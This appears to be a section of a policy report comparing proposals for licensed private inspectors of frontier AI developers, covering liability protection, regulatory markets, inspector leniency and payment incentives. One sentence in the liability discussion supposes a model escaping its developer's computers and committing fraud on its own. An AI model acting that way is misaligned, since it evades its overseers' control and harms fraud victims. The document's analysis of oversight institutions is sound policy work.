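**Punishment.** The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI companies have to INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, but the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members. Antitrust law would make it risky for members to punish a competitor on their own. An insurer could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear insurer does, but only if it had safety grades it trusted and developers needed the insurance.

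Export controls let the US government take an AI model off the market, but the nuclear regulator, the NRC, is a much better partner for a joint body because it can inspect plants regularly and order specific changes. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a White House commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling. Any new body would have supplemented strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

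A body that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Chinese developers would have no control over some of the most capable open-weight models. The companies that joined might also be those that most need a better reputation. King and Lenox warn that a common standard can be a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike. xAI signed the Accord despite its F for safety, so its membership alone is not a reason to think better of it.

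### Private inspectors for AI

Several plans would have private organisations inspect AI companies under government supervision. The plans differ mainly in whether companies must take part and what happens to those that fail inspection.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

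If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the protection would prevent the victims from suing the developer for negligence. They could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could also sue if the model had escaped from the developer's computers and committed the fraud itself, because that would not be misuse by someone else.

Ball argues that courts should not hold a developer responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology, just as they do not hold a telephone company responsible for fraud by phone. This argument is persuasive for ordinary crimes, but less so for a rare ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, that a developer could have found and blocked. Ball accepts that legislators could limit the protection to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage.

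California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, similarly proposed that the state attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes making private oversight compulsory. The government would decide what result it wanted and license several competing private regulators that could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set requirements and collect fines. Clark works for Anthropic, which the plan would cover. He and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019.

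For biological weapons, a panel of government-appointed experts would license companies that test AI models. An applicant would have to show that its tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. Applicants would choose their own testing methods, and the panel would keep checking whether those methods were good enough as models and attacks improved.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition between private regulators will attract investment and skilled engineers, who could invent better ways to test AI. They think governments are bad at this kind of innovation. They acknowledge that governments would still need enough experts to tell good private regulators from bad ones. Their plan would therefore reduce the government's shortage of technical staff but not eliminate it.

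The FRONTIER Act would also license evaluators, unlike Anthropic's draft bill. The FINRA-style organisation that the Trump administration considered would instead be a single body under the SEC. The SEC has experience supervising such an organisation but probably has little expertise in testing AI models.

| Plan | Who authorises inspectors? | Who pays? | Who inspects? | Who punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
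| Private governance bodies | A government commission | Probably the developers that choose certification | Licensed private bodies, once a year | The private body can withdraw legal protection; the commission can revoke the body's licence |
| Regulatory markets | The government | AI companies, which must hire a private regulator | Licensed private regulators | The private regulator can fine companies; the government can revoke its licence |
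| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | The government | Probably the developers | Licensed evaluators | The commerce secretary can suspend a model |
| A FINRA for AI | A public regulator, possibly the SEC | Member companies, if it copied FINRA | The organisation's staff | The organisation, with public review |

### Would companies choose the most lenient inspector?

If an AI company can choose its inspector, it may choose the one least likely to find a problem, and inspectors may become more lenient to attract customers. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about private overseers that the government doesn't supervise properly.

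Ball's answer is to make companies consider a body's other clients when choosing it. If a lenient body ignored violations and one of its clients then caused serious harm, the commission could revoke the body's licence. All its clients would then lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

For example, suppose a lenient body saves each client $10 million a year, losing legal protection would cost each client $200 million, and each client has a 2% chance per year of causing an accident that gets the body's licence revoked. A sole client would expect to lose $4 million a year, so it would still choose the lenient body. With two clients, each would expect to lose about $8 million, still less than it saves. With three, each would expect to lose almost $12 million, so the third company should go elsewhere.

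The threat therefore discourages companies from crowding into a lenient body, but in this example it would not stop the first two. This is a serious weakness because so few companies build frontier models. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

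Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators should compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because the government would set the safety results they all had to achieve. A government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report competitors that cheated. This approach works better for self-driving cars, whose accidents officials can count, than for preventing a catastrophe that may never have happened before.

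There may also be too few frontier developers to support several competing regulators. Losing one large customer could ruin a small regulator, so that customer would have a lot of influence over it. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and a global market in which one regulator could hold licences from many countries. A larger market would help, but the same few companies would still be the main customers for testing frontier models.

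The way a government pays inspectors also affects how hard they work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled private regulators that choose whether to pay for good detection methods, and AI companies that see this choice before deciding how safely to behave. They compared two kinds of government payment:

- With a **bounty**, the government pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Good detection scares companies into behaving safely, which leaves nothing to catch. The regulator earns no bounty and has a reason to stop spending money on detection, after which companies can become careless again.
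- With a **vigilant incentive**, the government pays the regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. If good detection costs an extra $1 million, a regulator that pays for it keeps any payment above that amount. A careless regulator misses the unsafe behaviour it encourages and loses the payment.

A vigilant incentive above $1 million therefore makes good detection worthwhile in this example. But the government needs its own testers to discover what the careless regulator missed. The basic model also assigns companies to regulators, so it doesn't show what happens when companies can choose their own.

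The most direct solution is to take that choice away from companies. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI model, but a government could use the same method by charging developers a fee, choosing their evaluators for them and having its own testing centre repeat some of the tests.
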